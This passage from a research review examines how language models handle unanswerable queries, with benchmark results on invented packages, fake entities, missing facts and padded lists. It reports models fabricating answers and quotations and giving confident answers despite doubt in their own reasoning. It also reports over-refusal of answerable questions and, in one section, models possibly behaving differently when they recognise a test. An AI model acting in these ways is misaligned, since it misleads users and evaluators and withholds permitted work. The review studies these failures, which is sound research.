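Kalai and colleagues' proof concerns abstentions that never earn a point, but "no such title exists" can earn one on the Q query because it is the right answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model should give that answer if it estimates that the list is probably empty. An uncertain model will still score higher by guessing a title if unsatisfiable queries are rare and its guesses are right often enough.

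### Objections and later work

Kalai and colleagues doubt that new hallucination tests will help much while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. If they are right, a separate set of unsatisfiable queries can measure invented answers but won't give developers much reason to reduce them. Adding such queries to a popular benchmark and giving credit for abstaining would affect developers' incentives more directly.

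Their case for this rests on a proof and a survey of scoring rules. The proof shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination benchmark scoring actually causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they invent answers.

In a related training study, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding only correctness often makes a model's confidence less accurate and increases wrong answers on other kinds of problems. They had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward, penalising the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90 percent confidence and 0.01 at 10 percent. The added score improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

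*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test that rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Both studies changed the training reward, so they support the claim that rewards matter but don't show that changing a public leaderboard would have the same effect.

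*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about benchmarks and extends it to the reward models used in training, which can favour long, confident replies over accurate ones. If so, developers could fix every benchmark and still train models to guess.

It is also unclear how well models can follow a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) distinguishes abstaining from following a threshold. A model that abstains on 30 percent of questions whether t is 0.5 or 0.9 isn't following the threshold. To test this, a designer can run the same queries at several thresholds and check whether the error rate falls as t rises.

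A penalty doesn't remove the need for solvable controls either. At t = 0.75, a model that answers everything and is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 per question, so it ranks below a model that always abstains and scores 0. This ranking is fair if a mistake is three times as bad as a right answer is good. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which varies with the problem and the user, and that a fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Their scheme also penalizes all mistakes equally, so naming a real García Márquez novel with the wrong first letter loses as many points as inventing one.

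## How often do models invent an answer when none exists?

Language models respond to impossible programming requests with made-up code more often than with a refusal. Dasu and colleagues sent 270 such requests, in six programming languages, to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models hallucinated code in 54 percent of responses and refused in 31 percent. The other 15 percent were sensible answers, such as ones that used the correct name for a misspelled package.

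The requests that allow a sensible answer lower the average hallucination rate. Most of them belong to a family of about 46 that includes misspelled names and altered versions of classic exercises. Without that family, the rate is just over 60 percent.

The rate of invented answers to impossible requests ranged from 23 percent for MiniMax-M3 to 90 percent for CodeLlama 7B. Models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to the 91 solvable controls. About 5 percent of the responses to controls contained hallucinations, and the models that hallucinated most on the controls also tended to hallucinate most on the impossible requests.

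One request was for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a nonexistent package on npm, the JavaScript registry. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on this request. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. In another case, gpt-oss 120B supported a false claim about processors with an invented quotation from an Intel manual.

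About two thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. In another 19 percent, the model warned that something might be wrong but wrote the code anyway. Such warnings accompanied 4 percent of the hallucinations by the two oldest models and 29 percent of those by the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Nearly half of the hallucinations would fail when run because they install or call something that doesn't exist, but 43 percent use only real components and are wrong in what the comments or explanation claim.

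### What makes an impossible request hard to refuse

Larger models were much better than smaller ones at recognising theoretical impossibilities, such as a program that would violate a theorem. Size helped less with packages and language features that sound real but don't exist. The table shows hallucination rates by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training (7B means 7 billion).

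| Model size | Number of models | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages. A likely reason is that textbooks state which problems are impossible, but no text lists the packages that nobody has published.

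Dasu and colleagues ran the models of up to 32B in a compressed form and the larger ones at full precision, so differences by size may partly reflect compression. With 17 models, the trend for nonexistent packages and features could also be due to chance (p = 0.059). The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which share a training recipe. Each hallucinated on 46 percent of the impossible requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26 against 30 percent) and about as often on nonexistent packages and features (80 against 79 percent).

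Models hallucinated far less often when a request looked suspicious. They did so on 14 percent of requests with a misspelled package name but on 94 percent of requests for a plausible npm package that doesn't exist. Part of this gap arises because a model can easily correct a misspelling by using the real package. But rates also varied among invented names, from 94 percent for npm and 87 percent for Rust to 63 percent for Python and 33 percent for Java.

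A benchmark of odd-looking unanswerable requests will understate how often models invent answers to ordinary-looking ones. In KITAB, a query for García Márquez titles that start with B is probably a harder control than a query for titles that start with Q, because nothing about B suggests that the list is empty.

The wording around a request also seems to affect how often models invent an answer. Dasu and colleagues placed each request in one of ten templates. The hallucination rate was 64 percent when the template presented the task as writing internal documentation, compared with 44 percent for a "quick question" and 43 percent for a request from someone learning the language. The gap between the documentation template and the two question templates was 21 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 34). Templates that mentioned a deadline or a demanding boss had rates in between,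 so social pressure doesn't explain the pattern. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models comply more when a task sounds like approved, routine work.

Each request appeared in only one template, so differences between the requests could explain some of the gap. Adjusting for request type did not change the order of the templates, but running every request in all ten templates would be a better test.

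The choice of request explained 34 percent of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15 percent. All 17 models invented an answer to eleven of the requests, and none did for ten others. Those 21 requests can't show which model is better, and a benchmark with more of either kind would produce a very different overall rate of invented answers for the same models.

### Names that refer to nothing

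Jung and Gonen found a similarly wide range with PhantomBench, their set of invented terms and names. They tested six small open-weight models on the whole set. Among these, Llama 3.1 8B gave information about the nonexistent thing in 7.3 percent of its responses, Qwen 2.5 7B in 9.1 percent, Mistral 7B in 33.9 percent and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3 percent.

The six models hallucinated on 16.2 percent of prompts that asked whether the thing existed and on 33.4 percent of prompts that asked what it meant. Jung and Gonen tested more models on smaller subsets. These are the hallucination rates for some of them on about a thousand invented technical terms:

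| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

GPT-OSS 20B almost never answered that a term existed when asked directly, yet it explained the meaning of more than half of the terms. The models in ConInstruct behaved similarly. They could detect conflicting instructions when asked to look for them but seldom mentioned the conflict while carrying out the task.

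The effect of presupposing that something exists varies, however. Llama 3.1 8B did better on dates than on direct questions about existence. For invented names of events, works and places, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally badly when asked about existence (29.3 percent) and about meaning (28.6 percent). A low rate of invented answers on dates can also be misleading, because a response that there is no recorded date counts as abstention even if it treats the thing as real.

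A response that abstains can still contain invented claims. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false claims about related things in 11. For the Q query, such a response would correctly say that no title starts with Q, then recommend a García Márquez novel that doesn't exist.

Models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found extreme cases in *HalluLens*, which tested 13 models on invented things, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", and on short factual questions taken from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 405B accepted only 6.9 percent of the invented things as real but declined to answer 56.8 percent of the factual questions. GPT-4o declined only 4.1 percent of the factual questions but accepted 42.3 percent of the invented things.

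Models that decline more factual questions don't always accept fewer invented things. Claude 3 Haiku declined 63.6 percent of the factual questions and still accepted 39.8 percent of the invented things. The factual questions also aren't matched controls. Bang and colleagues count every refusal on them as an error because Wikipedia was presumably in the models' training data, but a model that can't recall an obscure fact is right to decline.

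When models abstain on invented concepts, they may be reacting to unfamiliar names rather than recognizing that the concepts don't exist. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset, Jung and Gonen found that abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.76) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.32). If so, a model that abstains when asked for an obscure author's book starting with Q may also abstain when one of that author's little-known books does start with Q.

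### Unanswerable mathematics and flawed documents

Removing one fact can make a math problem unanswerable. *TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) generates word problems about food prices in which each fact leads to the next. One problem gives the price of a burger, then relates the price of scrambled eggs to the burger's price and the price of a sandwich to the eggs' price. Without the fact that links the eggs to the burger, the price of the sandwich is impossible to work out.

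The instructions told models to say so if a problem lacked the necessary information. The table shows how often two OpenAI models gave a price anyway, with and without six worked examples in the prompt, three of which were unanswerable. The first column shows the number of facts needed to solve the original problem.

| Facts needed | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o with examples | o3-mini with examples |
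|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% | 44.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 25.2% | 28.8% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 47.4% | 19.2% | 41.8% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 64.0% | 25.6% | 51.0% | 3.0% |

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these failures, since GPT-4o solved 84 percent of the answerable problems with eight facts and o3-mini solved every answerable problem in the test. The two models seem to have failed for different reasons. GPT-4o did worse as the chain of facts grew, and worst when the missing fact was near the middle. On short problems, o3-mini often detected that something was missing but made an assumption to reach a price.

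The worked examples almost eliminated o3-mini's invented prices, which suggests it could identify unanswerable problems but didn't treat "unanswerable" as an acceptable reply. Ouyang didn't include the examples when testing the answerable problems, though, so the examples may also have made o3-mini reject some problems it could solve.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did something similar with documents in *RefusalBench*. They took questions that strong models had answered correctly and edited the question or the text so that the text no longer supported an answer. In one case, they changed a question about when "the East India Company" took control of India to ask about "the company", and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the text. Because the models could answer the originals, a failure on the edited version is probably due to the edit.

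The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused correctly on 73.0 percent of the unanswerable questions about a single document. With several documents, the best result was 47.4 percent, by DeepSeek-R1. A correct refusal had to name the right type of flaw, so the rest include refusals that named the wrong type as well as invented answers. For example, one type of question asks for more detail than the text contains, such as a city's average income when the text gives only two salaries. On single-document questions of this type, models answered 6 percent on average and named the intended flaw in 8 percent. They usually chose "missing information" instead, which is a reasonable description of the problem.

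In Muhamed and colleagues' test, GPT-4o refused all but 4.3 percent of the unanswerable single-document questions, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the answerable ones. In Ouyang's test, the same model wrongly called at most 3 percent of the answerable problems unanswerable. Some of the difference is probably because Muhamed and colleagues' answerable questions had small flaws that a careful reader could resolve. How often a model over-refuses in one test is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

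### Do larger models abstain more reliably?

The results conflict on whether larger models do better. In Ouyang's test, Llama 3.1 8B invented prices for 80 to 86 percent of the unanswerable problems, depending on their length, and Llama 3.1 70B for 25 to 65 percent. Muhamed and colleagues found that the same increase in size tripled the share of correct refusals, but the share stayed below 17 percent in a family of Qwen models at every size from 0.5B to 72B.

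Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no effect of model size when they averaged over the 20 datasets in AbstentionBench, even between Llama models with 8B and 405B parameters. On PhantomBench, the largest models were sometimes worse. Qwen 3 models generally improved up to 14B, but the 32B version did much worse. When asked where invented events and other named things took place, it gave a location 43 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the 14B version. Llama 3 70B gave a meaning for 51 percent of the invented terms, twice the rate of the 8B version.

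Most of these results fit the pattern Dasu and colleagues found. Larger models are better at working out that a request is impossible, which helps with theorems and missing facts in arithmetic. They aren't reliably better at recognising that a name refers to nothing, perhaps because they know more about similar real things and can produce a more convincing guess. An average over many kinds of unanswerable question could hide both effects.

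Llama 3.1 405B is an exception. In Bang and colleagues' test, it accepted 6.9 percent of the invented things, while the 70B version accepted 24.0 percent. But the 8B version also accepted fewer than the 70B version, at 13.2 percent.

Specialised training doesn't have a consistent effect either. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B hallucinated in 47 percent of responses, compared with 90 percent for the general model it builds on. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, hallucinated on 90 percent of prompts about invented legal terms, while its general counterpart did so on 64 percent.

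### Does reasoning help?

Researchers have tested both training a model to reason and letting it reason for longer. To study training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24 percent less on average, although s1.1, the one based on Qwen 2.5 32B, gave more correct answers to solvable problems. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, the main subjects of reasoning training.

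Another comparison points to the same cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of the model Tülu 3 from successive training stages. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages, then fell after a stage that rewarded answers a program could check. They suggest that such rewards favour definite answers. This evidence is fairly strong because the models in each comparison differ mainly in their training, but it covers only a few models, all from 2025 or earlier.

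Evidence on longer reasoning is more mixed. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the reasoning limit of s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed level or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were inconsistent. Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for extra reasoning, and its share of correct refusals rose by less than one percentage point.

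On PhantomBench, by contrast, more reasoning seemed to help. GPT-OSS 20B gave meanings for 41 percent of invented terms at medium effort, down from 55 percent at low effort. But these figures include only the responses that the model finished, and at medium effort it often ran out of tokens. If it ran out more often on terms that it would have explained, the figures overstate the improvement.

MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate in Dasu and colleagues' test and was the only model that did much better than the rest on plausible invented names. It is also a reasoning model that deliberates at length, and it reached the 16,384-token limit without answering on 28 of the 361 prompts, including 8 of the 91 solvable controls. When Dasu and colleagues repeated those 28 prompts with a limit of 131,072 tokens, the model still didn't answer five of them.

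Reasoning models sometimes give a definite answer even after their written reasoning has identified a problem with the question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning often expressed doubt while the final answer did not. Erziev (2025), in *BSBench*, found the same pattern after replacing the correct option in multiple-choice science questions with "This is a sample answer". In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning stated that option B was the closest but still not accurate, and that the question might contain an error, but its final answer was B. The required single-letter format may have contributed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a study of reasoning models, likewise concludes that they internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain.

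In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small model without reasoning training. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", where the country is invented, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier separated invented things from real ones perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

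Strengthening the internal signal that distinguishes invented things from real ones didn't reliably make the model refuse, and one version made it fabricate more. A different adjustment, closer to the signal for refusing, made it refuse on 60 percent of plausible fakes such as "the Treaty of Valmora" and 73 percent of obvious ones. These experiments used small sets of questions. The classifier could also distinguish obscure real things from famous ones, so the model may represent how familiar a name is rather than whether the thing exists.

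### The strongest closed models

Companies don't release the parameters of their strongest models, and most of the tests above used open-weight models or closed models from 2025 or earlier. In an October 2026 study, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested eight newer closed models. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research on the Arctic. Each question had two versions, one with the correct option and one with another wrong option in its place. Both included the option "I abstain from answering".

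The table shows how often each model abstained:

| Model | Correct option present | Correct option removed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
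| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on about half of the questions whether or not a correct option was present. Without the first column, its abstention rate would make it look far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash at noticing that no option was right.

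The small difference is surprising because the models could answer many of the questions. The published scores imply that GPT-5.6 Sol chose the correct option about 58 percent of the time when it was available. Allowing for one-in-four guesses, it could answer roughly 40 percent of the questions without guessing. If it had abstained whenever the correct option was missing from those questions, its abstention rate would have risen by about 40 points instead of 1.9.

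When the options included the correct answer, GPT-6 Astra answered only 37 percent of questions but was right on about nine in ten of those, which suggests that its high abstention rate isn't just excessive caution. Removing the correct answer lowered the share it answered only to 26 percent, so it often chose a wrong option on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

The test may overstate the problem, because "I abstain from answering" does not mean "none of these is correct". A model that was confident that all the options were wrong had no option for that. Also, no Arctic expert checked the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible. Wilcox and colleagues could test whether the missing option mattered by rerunning the questions with "none of these" added.

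Some developers publish the results of related pre-release tests in a system card. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers questions with false premises and "input hallucination", in which a model acts as if it had material or tools that it lacks. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, the model responded honestly to 80.0 percent of the false premises, up from 76.0 percent for the best earlier Claude model. The improvement was larger for missing context (93.8 percent, up from 80.8) and for missing tools or abilities (84.8 percent, up from 61.8). Earlier models often made up results for database queries they could not run, whereas Mythos Preview stated that it had no database tool.

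False premises remained the hardest of the three for Mythos Preview. This agrees with the PhantomBench result that models hallucinate more when a question presupposes that something exists.

Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model will admit ignorance. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. It ranked only 15th for how often a model admits ignorance or declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience asks about real facts, so these rankings are indirect evidence of how models handle unsatisfiable queries.

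### Do models recognise trick queries as tests?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model's response will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take the model's awareness of evaluations into account.

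That warning concerns alignment tests in general. No published study seems to measure how often models identify an unsatisfiable query as a trap. Such identification could account for the lower hallucination rates on odd-looking requests and casual questions, but there are simpler explanations. For example, a model can detect a misspelled name without identifying the query as a test.

A designer could check whether recognizing a possible test affects abstention by separating replies whose written reasoning mentions a test from those whose reasoning doesn't. The order of the reasoning would also matter. If a model tries and fails to recall a package before mentioning a possible test, it has found the problem by itself. If it mentions the test first, it may be abstaining because of how the query looks.

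Solvable controls also help to show whether a model refuses out of general suspicion, because a model that merely distrusts a style of request should refuse some solvable requests in that style. The 17 models in Dasu and colleagues' test refused only one in 1,547 solvable requests, so general suspicion is unlikely to explain their refusals. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models abstained far more often when a correct option was present, and their abstention rates alone can't distinguish suspicion from caution or ignorance.

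## Why do models list more items than exist?

A model can add false entries to a list because the request states a number, because the output format has slots to fill, or because the model tends to keep listing even when neither is present. To separate these causes, a researcher has to change one and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

Barali and Paudel did this for the output format. They gave models 558 real documents, including emails, shop receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports, and asked them to list the items of one kind in each, such as the requests in an email. Each document contained between 0 and 6 such items. The main test used eight open-weight models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters. Before the full run, they registered their main comparisons and their definition of a correct output, which left them little room to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

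### A minimum number of entries

Software that passes a model's output to other programs usually needs it in a fixed format. A schema is a machine-readable description of that format. For example, it can require a list called "requests" with at least three entries. A developer can put the schema only in the prompt, where the model can ignore it, or can use enforced decoding as well. Each time the model chooses its next token, enforced decoding rules out every token that would break the schema. If the minimum is three, the model can't close the list after one entry.

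For the email that ended with "Thanks, Alan", only the prompt set the minimum of three items, so Qwen3.5-9B could have stopped after the one real request. Instead, it also listed the sign-off and a remark that contained no request.

A list over-counts when it has more substantive entries than there are true items. Placeholders such as "N/A" and repeats of earlier entries don't count as substantive. The measure is slightly crude because it compares only totals. It misses a false item if the list also omits a true one, and it treats splitting one request into two entries as over-counting.

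The table gives the results for documents with fewer items than the stated number k, which was 3 or 5. The last column covers documents with at least one true item.

| Condition | Lists that over-count | True items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to k" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum of k shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
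| Minimum of k shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum shown, with a line allowing fewer | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

Setting a minimum list length that models could ignore raised over-count by about 21 percentage points. The share of missed items hardly changed, so the extra entries were not true items that the models would otherwise have missed. When the decoder enforced the minimum, nine lists in ten were too long, largely because the model had to fill every required place and could vary only what it put there.

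When models saw no number, 34.5 percent of their lists were too long because of ordinary errors, such as mistaking a remark for a request. To exclude these errors, Barali and Paudel separately examined the documents for which a model had listed the right number of entries without seeing a number. On these documents, showing a minimum made 35.2 percent of the lists too long, while showing a maximum made only 5.0 percent too long.

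The model with the lowest over-count when no number was shown, Gemma 4 31B, also had the largest increase of the eight models when shown a minimum, from 14.4 to 62.5 percent. Over-count fell only for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, where the scoring program couldn't read it. Six other open-weight models, run on commercial hosting services, all wrote longer lists when shown a minimum.

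### Documents with nothing to list

The correct list was empty for 105 of the documents, which makes them direct negative controls. The stated number for these documents was 1, so the schema called only for a non-empty list.

| Condition | Outputs with at least one substantive entry |
|---|---|
| No number | 34.9% |
| "Up to 1" in the instruction | 43.7% |
| "Exactly 1" in the instruction | 46.5% |
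| Maximum of 1 shown | 33.9% |
| Minimum of 1 shown | 42.3% |
| Minimum shown, with a line allowing fewer | 31.8% |
| Minimum enforced | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 30.0% |

Models listed something in about a third of cases even when the prompt contained no number. Showing a minimum of one raised this rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 20.0 points for gpt-oss-20b and 15.2 for Gemma 4 31B, but less than 8 for each of the other six models.

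Enforcing the minimum added 47.5 points. The figure stays below 100 percent because a model can fill the required slot with something that isn't an item, such as "none found". The models did this in fewer than a fifth of cases, unless the prompt and schema explicitly allowed "N/A".

A minimum of one is also the most likely to matter in practice. Barali and Paudel found that 7.7 percent of 9,542 real schemas required at least one item in a list of strings or records, a requirement that no truthful answer can meet when the document is empty. Only 0.3 percent required two or more.

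### What fills the lists

When the model was shown a minimum, most of the extra entries (62.9 percent) were text from the document that wasn't the requested kind of item. Another 7.5 percent were pieces of a true item that the model had split. The matching program labelled the other 29.5 percent as invented, but a manual check found that only 69 percent of such labels were correct. Correcting for this lowers the invented share to 23.4 percent.

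For example, one receipt listed a single purchase, almond chocolate cream cheese. Qwen3.5-9B, required to list at least three items, added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". When Olmo 3.1 32B had to list abilities and duties from a job advertisement, but not tools, it added "Java" and "Python". Models also invented items. Ministral 3 14B listed the three drug types in a case report, then added "coronary angiography contrast agent (if applicable)", which the report didn't mention.

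Developers often check for invented entries by searching for each entry in the source document. This check caught nearly all the invented entries, but when the model was shown a minimum number of items, 46.6 percent of all extra entries passed. The check also rejected about a fifth of the true items, presumably because the model had reworded them.

### Forms that leave no room for "nothing"

A form can also require information that doesn't exist. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models social media posts with their like and reply counts, but none of the replies themselves. The models had to describe how people were reacting, so any description they gave was invented.

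Each model answered in three formats: prose, a form where every field allowed an answer such as "insufficient evidence", and a form whose required fields had no such option. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
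| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models, average | 91% | 94% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The result for GPT-5.5 is hard to explain otherwise, because the same model almost always declined when answering in prose. The evidence is much weaker for the open-weight models. They already invented reactions in 91 percent of prose answers, so the form could not raise the rate much. The rate rose by more than 20 points for only one of the nine, a small Gemma 4 model, which went from 65 to 100 percent.

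Two Claude models had low rates largely because they refused to fill in the form, not because they filled it in honestly. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all 40 of the forms with required fields and explained in prose why nobody could complete them. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 39 of 53. A program that accepts only completed forms would treat such a reply as a failure, but a person could read it and see what was missing.

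The type of field also made a large difference. In a second test, the input was a customer support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed menu and invented one in all 20 trials. When the field called for a quotation from the customer, it wrote "no quote available" every time. When it had to list a minimum number of main complaints, it invented content in only 3 of the 20 trials. This result suggests that GPT-5.5 could usually fit a disclaimer into such a list, although Usman counts these lists among the places where a disclaimer doesn't fit.

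When the ticket included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models completed every field correctly in all 20 trials. These solvable controls show that a general reluctance to fill in forms did not cause the refusals.

KITAB's output template lies between these cases, since it has no line for "none" but sets no minimum.

### Numbers in the request

A request that states how many items there are can pressure a model to list that many, even without a form to fill in. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. Each passage had between three and seven errors, according to one annotator. One version of the prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two.

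The two claims differed by four errors. For GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of errors reported changed by 3.3 to 3.7, or 82 to 94 percent of that difference. For two Gemini models it changed by about 0.2 or less, so this kind of pressure doesn't affect every model. The Gemini models also reported too few errors under every prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether they were unaffected by the claimed number or tended to write short lists.

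One passage had four errors. When the prompt didn't give the number of errors, GPT-4o reported only one, the word "theirselves". When told there were six, it reported that error again and added five false ones, four of them nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. It missed the other three real errors both times.

A stated number can also shorten a list, and even a false number can bring the list closer to the correct length. When the prompt gave no number, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 too many errors on average. When the prompt overstated the number of errors by two, the model reported exactly two too many.

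Barali and Paudel also found that short lists grew and long lists shrank toward the requested number. Asking for "up to k" or "exactly k" items shortened the lists on average, but a larger share of them had too many items. Suppose two documents contain one item each, and a model lists one entry for the first and nine for the second. If a request for exactly three makes both lists three entries long, the average falls from five to three, but both lists are too long instead of one. A designer should therefore report the share of lists with too many items as well as the average length.

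### Is the model only following instructions?

A model may list more items than exist because the schema instructs it to. If the prompt says "List all the requests" and the schema requires at least three entries, no list of true items can satisfy both instructions for an email with one request. A model that returns three entries has obeyed the schema, and tests of instruction following usually reward models for meeting a required number. On this view, the person who wrote the schema is at fault.

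Barali and Paudel accept that this is partly true, but they still count padding as a failure for three reasons. First, the instruction concerns one specific document, while a developer writes a schema once for many documents. Second, the items in a short list are correct, while a padded list is wrong but passes every format check. Third, if the minimum took priority, any filler would be acceptable, including invented items. Their main measure, the change in list length, doesn't depend on whether padding counts as a failure.

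Further controls tested whether the minimum itself was responsible. Showing a maximum, which also adds a number to the schema, left over-count almost unchanged. A minimum didn't lengthen the lists for documents that already contained enough items. When the prompt also included a line saying that fewer items were fine, seven of the eight models wrote shorter lists than with the minimum alone.

These controls show that the minimum causes the padding, but they don't refute the objection, because a model that stops padding when permitted may well have treated the minimum as an order. The results for "up to k" are harder to explain as obedience. That wording allows any smaller number, including none, yet it raised over-count from 34.5 to 42.7 percent, and from 34.9 to 43.7 percent on the empty documents. Even the instruction "Do not include more than k requests", with its equivalents for other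 items, produced 40.0 percent. The number itself therefore seems to act as a target, although these instructions also dropped the word "all", so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

Yang also cautions that the experiment can't distinguish following an instruction from anchoring, the human tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard. The prompt gave a false count of the errors, so a model that invented some may have been relying on that count.

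A model could also have satisfied both instructions in the schema experiment by listing the true items and then writing "N/A" or a note. When models were shown a minimum, only 5.6 percent of outputs indicated that the list was short without padding it.

### Lists that run on without a number

Older experiments show more directly how a list can continue after the true items run out. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models the opening of a list, such as "The following 25 planets are in our solar system". Each of their 95 questions had at most 10 correct answers according to the appendix, or 15 according to the main text. Models usually gave the correct answers first, then false ones, then repeats.

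When listing planets, one model gave the eight real ones, then Pluto, then the asteroids Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It repeated the asteroids until it reached 25, then started the whole list again. Ivgi and colleagues count Pluto and the asteroids as hallucinations, although they are real objects of the wrong kind, like the "SUB TOTAL" on the receipt.

The models still gave false answers when the researchers removed the number 25. In Pythia, a family of research models trained only to continue text, false answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2 per list as the models grew larger, while repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7. Such models rarely end a text by themselves, so a list that never stops is partly a result of their training.

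Later training to follow instructions taught models to end their replies, but it didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told instruction-trained models to give only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, nearly all the models gave more false answers than before.

In the same study, the researchers created unsatisfiable queries by replacing the subjects of 100 list questions with invented ones, such as a Japanese comic artist called Haru Tanemura. None of the Pythia models abstained. The share of invented answers was over 30 percent for models with at least a billion parameters but about 15 percent for smaller ones, because the smaller models mostly repeated themselves. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of why models list nonexistent items than of how often current models do so.

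### Knowing when to stop

Knowing when a list is complete is hard even for a system that can search the web. Gupta and colleagues describe the problem as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". A model that recalls no García Márquez title starting with Q has to make the same distinction.

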